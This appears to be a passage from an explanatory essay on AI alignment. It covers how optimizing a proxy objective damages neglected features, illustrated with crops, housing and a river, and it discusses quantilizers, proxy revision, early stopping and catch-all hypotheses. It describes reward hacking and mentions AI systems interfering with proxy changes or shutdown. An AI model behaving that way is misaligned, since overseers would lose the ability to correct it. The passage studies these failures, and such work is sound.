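The penalty can still fail on a distant state when the state's features are familiar. In the fertilizer example, the penalty amounts to subtracting a multiple of the score's standard deviation. Subtracting two standard deviations did not restrain the system with linear hypotheses, and no other multiple makes it stop near the 10 units that farmers have tried. It uses as much fertilizer as it can get if the multiple is below 98, and none if it is above 98. Adding x² to the list of features would help, but someone would have to think of it.

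The penalty depends on a state only through φ, so it can't detect a neglected feature. It can still reduce the pressure on the river indirectly. If the penalty stops crops at 3.2 and leaves housing at 3, the system needs little more for crops than at (3, 3, 3), and the river need not fall below about 2.8. But the system has no reason to save the river if something else starts to damage it.

### Choosing at random among good plans

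A *quantilizer* can protect features that appear nowhere in its model. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in the post *New paper* (2015). Her abstract gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, the probabilities with which some trusted source, such as experienced people, would choose each plan. It works in three steps:

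1. Rank all plans by their proxy score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If several plans tie at the cut-off, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution. With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the plans that the trusted source might have chosen.

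Write P(x) for the base probability of plan x and Q(x) for the quantilizer's. The plans it keeps have a total base probability of q, and dividing each by q makes them add up to one, so Q(x) is never more than P(x)/q. For any cost c(x) that is never negative,

Σₓ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σₓ P(x)c(x).

A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base behaviour. This holds even if nobody can write down c, which may depend on features that no hypothesis includes.

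Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the plans that the valley's managers would choose destroys the river. These plans may well have the highest proxy scores, because they free the most resources for crops. If they do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has all of them in its top 1% and picks one with probability 1 in 100, while a maximizer always picks one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. The choice is probably safe even if nobody can tell whether any particular apple is good.

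As q falls, the proxy score rises more and more slowly, while the risk grows in proportion to 1/q. If the scores of base plans follow a normal distribution, the trade-off looks like this.

| q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base average | Limit on a base risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
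| 0.0001 | 3.96 | No limit |

A system that writes 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest score can multiply the base risk of a harmful plan by at most 100, because a harmful plan can be kept only if it is among the 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same limit. Coste and colleagues' system wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, so it could multiply a base risk by as much as 12,500.

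### What the base behaviour has to be like

The bound is useful only if the base behaviour has very low expected harm. This condition is easier to meet for rare disasters than for common, minor harms. If an ordinary plan lowers the river by 0.1 points on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might lower it by 10 points.

*When to use quantilization* deals with this by requiring the reward function to account for mistakes that the teachers often make themselves, though it may omit other possible failures. The quantilizer then guards against harm from things people rarely do. This condition seems reasonable for accidents that people notice, but less so for slow pollution, which the valley's managers might cause every day without knowing it.

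Establishing that a base risk is low also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 plans destroys the river, someone would have to observe about 30,000 plans without a disaster. That record would apply only to similar conditions. Plans that were safe in ordinary years might be dangerous in a flood. So a quantilizer protects against unvisited states only if its base behaviour stays safe in them or rarely enters them.

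*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. The obvious source is a model trained to imitate people. Such a model can reproduce common behaviour well and still be wrong about rare plans. If people never choose a disastrous plan but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, then with q = 0.01 the limit on the chance of choosing it is 1 in 10.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If the valley's managers make 100 independent decisions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the river, their risk for the year is about 1%. A quantilizer that reached its limit of 1 in 100 on every decision would have a 63% chance of destroying the river within the year. Choosing a single plan for the whole year doesn't solve this, because the limit would then be 100 times the base risk of 1%, or 100%. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers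 to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, so the computation is manageable, but the accumulation of risk seems harder to solve.

Researchers disagree about whether the protection is worth the lost performance. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers as a possible way forward, partly because they might be easier to redirect than a maximizer once people discover a mistake in the values. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that optimizing less strongly will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts planning everywhere and not only where the proxy is wrong.

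The usefulness of a quantilizer probably depends on the task. An improvement of 2.67 standard deviations is substantial for scheduling irrigation, where people's plans are already decent. But a quantilizer based on human plans will hardly ever choose a plan that no person would have thought of, and such plans are a large part of the reason for building a very capable system.

### Changing the objective as the world changes

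People can also use a proxy for a while and replace it before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that people inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, send a new one or switch the robot off.

Inspection alone does not guarantee people any gain. In the worst case, the robot lowers the river very fast for a tiny gain in crops and does serious damage before the first inspection. By Proposition 3, the most people can guarantee themselves against such a robot is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, one that lowers neglected features only as far as needed to raise the proxy.

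Their Theorem 3 uses sensitivity, the extra utility a feature yields per extra unit of resources. If the proxy consists of the features with the highest current sensitivities, then near the current state any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, because the robot moves resources from features where they add less utility to features where they add more. The theorem assumes that each further increase in a feature takes at least as many resources as the one before and adds no more utility.

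Suppose the valley's features are at (2, 3, 3.6), with 4 units spent on crops, 8 on housing and 12 on the river. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to spending, so people who can name only one feature should name crops. The robot might then move units from housing to crops. When each has 6 units, true utility has risen from 8.6 to 8.8. If nobody intervenes, the robot continues until the housing feature is at −10 and true utility is −2.8.

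People have to step in when crops and housing tie. They can't continue by naming one feature, because the two now share the highest sensitivity. If they can name both, the robot can take resources from the river until all three features are at 3. The guarantee for repeated steps also requires the robot to change the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and not to interfere when they change its proxy.

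Proposition 5 combines this with the earlier restriction. At each step, the proxy contains the features with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and everything else stays fixed. From (2, 3, 3.6), the process trades the river against crops while housing stays at 3, and it reaches (3, 3, 3) directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, the process always converges to the best state.

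Neth objects that under these assumptions people would have no reason to use a proxy. Any feature may enter the proxy at any step, so people must be able to measure every feature. To find the sensitivities, they must also measure true utility and hold fixed the features they found too hard to include. He adds that the convergence result relies on compactness, which he considers too restrictive.

The objection seems decisive against Proposition 5 as a practical method, but less so against Theorem 3. People often know what they need most at the moment, even if they can't write down a function that covers every situation. Villagers with enough food but dirty water can ask for cleaner water. But they need to notice that the water is dirty and that river quality has become more urgent than their last request.

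### Stopping before the damage

Neth considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start to get worse, then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even this strategy doesn't guarantee an improvement, since true utility may fall from the start.

Delays make the strategy harder to apply. Suppose the valley begins at (2, 3, 3.6) again and the system moves one unit of resources a month from the river to crops. True utility peaks at 9 after four months. If reports on the river arrive six months late, people first see a decline after ten months. By then, true utility has fallen to 7.8, below where it started.

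People also have to work out why true utility is falling. Neth points out that a natural disaster or hostile agents may lower it while the optimization itself is helping. In the valley, people might stop a useful system because of a drought, or blame a drought for damage that the system did. The strategy also assumes that the system lets people switch it off. Neth considers ensuring this arguably an easier problem than constructing the best proxy for every state.

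In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) calculate when to stop training on a proxy reward without observing the true reward. They represent a policy by its discounted visit counts, one for each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then turns and continues along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, a policy that starts in the interior improves on both until the first turn, after which the true reward may fall.

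Suppose the path now makes an angle ψ with the proxy, and the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case, the path makes an angle of ψ + θ with the true reward, which keeps rising only if that sum is below 90°. This is the same as requiring

cos ψ > sin θ,

where cos ψ is the proxy's current rate of increase as a share of its highest possible rate. With θ at 30°, training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half that rate.

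Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases; early stopping prevented the fall in every case. But the method lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even when further training might have increased the true reward.

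The method doesn't need a list of features, but θ has to be large enough to allow for whatever the proxy left out. Suppose the designers in the valley think only about crops and housing. They compare the mean weights, (2, 1), with equal weights, (1, 1), and find an angle of 18°. With the river included, the angle between (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) is 39°. (The paper measures the angle after accounting for which policies are possible, so these figures are only an illustration.) Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the true angle exceeds θ, stopping early may do as badly in the worst case as not stopping at all. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which would help if the experts take the river into account.

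Another way to limit optimization is to shorten the period over which a system pursues its goals. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward declined less for short-sighted agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes work by Farquhar and colleagues in which training ignored outcomes beyond a limited horizon and used a judge's approval instead. Their language-model agents avoided multi-step reward hacking. Avoiding slow damage to a river would still depend on whether the judge foresaw it when approving each step.

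### A hypothesis that something else matters

A designer who expects to have missed something might reserve some probability for it. Suppose the valley's two hypotheses share 90%, and the remaining 10% goes to a *catch-all* hypothesis that something else matters. To include the catch-all in the average, the system needs a score for every state, and "something else matters" doesn't specify any. If the catch-all gives every state the same score, it adds a constant to the mean and changes no decision. If it is a collection of random functions that are as likely to favour a change as to oppose it, their scores average out to zero. In both cases, the system still maximizes 2a + b.

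The catch-all could be about the scores themselves, for example that some contain large errors. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in 90% of scores and 10 in the other 10%. On average, a plan that scores 2 is then worth about 1.8, and a plan that scores 3 is worth about 1.6. A plan that scores 5 is worth only about 0.05, because so high a score almost certainly comes from a large error.

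The *AISC team report*, by a group that worked on the problem in 2023, gives a similar example in which each plan's error has its own randomly drawn standard deviation. The expected true value also rises with the proxy at first, then falls back towards the average at very high scores. A system with such beliefs would distrust a score of 980 for fertilizer after seeing only scores below 10, but it would have no such reason to distrust the plan that ruins the river, which scores 11 while the best state scores 9.

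The team's best guess is that a good prior would have to contain everything the designers know about where the proxy might fail, including rules such as not killing people. They also point out that an estimated distribution of errors is a proxy for the correct one. Adding beliefs about how that estimate might be wrong creates the same problem one level up, and the team doubts that further levels help.

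A simpler way to give the catch-all content is a penalty on novelty. Suppose it subtracts 5 points for each point by which any measured feature departs from its current value. Starting from (3, 3, 3), the system then maximizes

0.9(2a + b) − 0.5(|a − 3| + |b − 3| + |c − 3|).

The result is about (3.5, 3, 2.2), with a true utility of 8.7. A penalty of 9 points or more would stop the system from changing anything, even for the better. Like the robot that avoided gold as well as lava, the system can't distinguish good novelty from bad.

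The catch-all keeps the river at 2.2 instead of −10, which prevents nearly all the damage without anyone deciding what the river is worth. But the penalty applies to the river only because c is among the measured features. Without a gauge, the last term drops out of the formula, and the system goes to (4, 3, −10), as it did with no catch-all.
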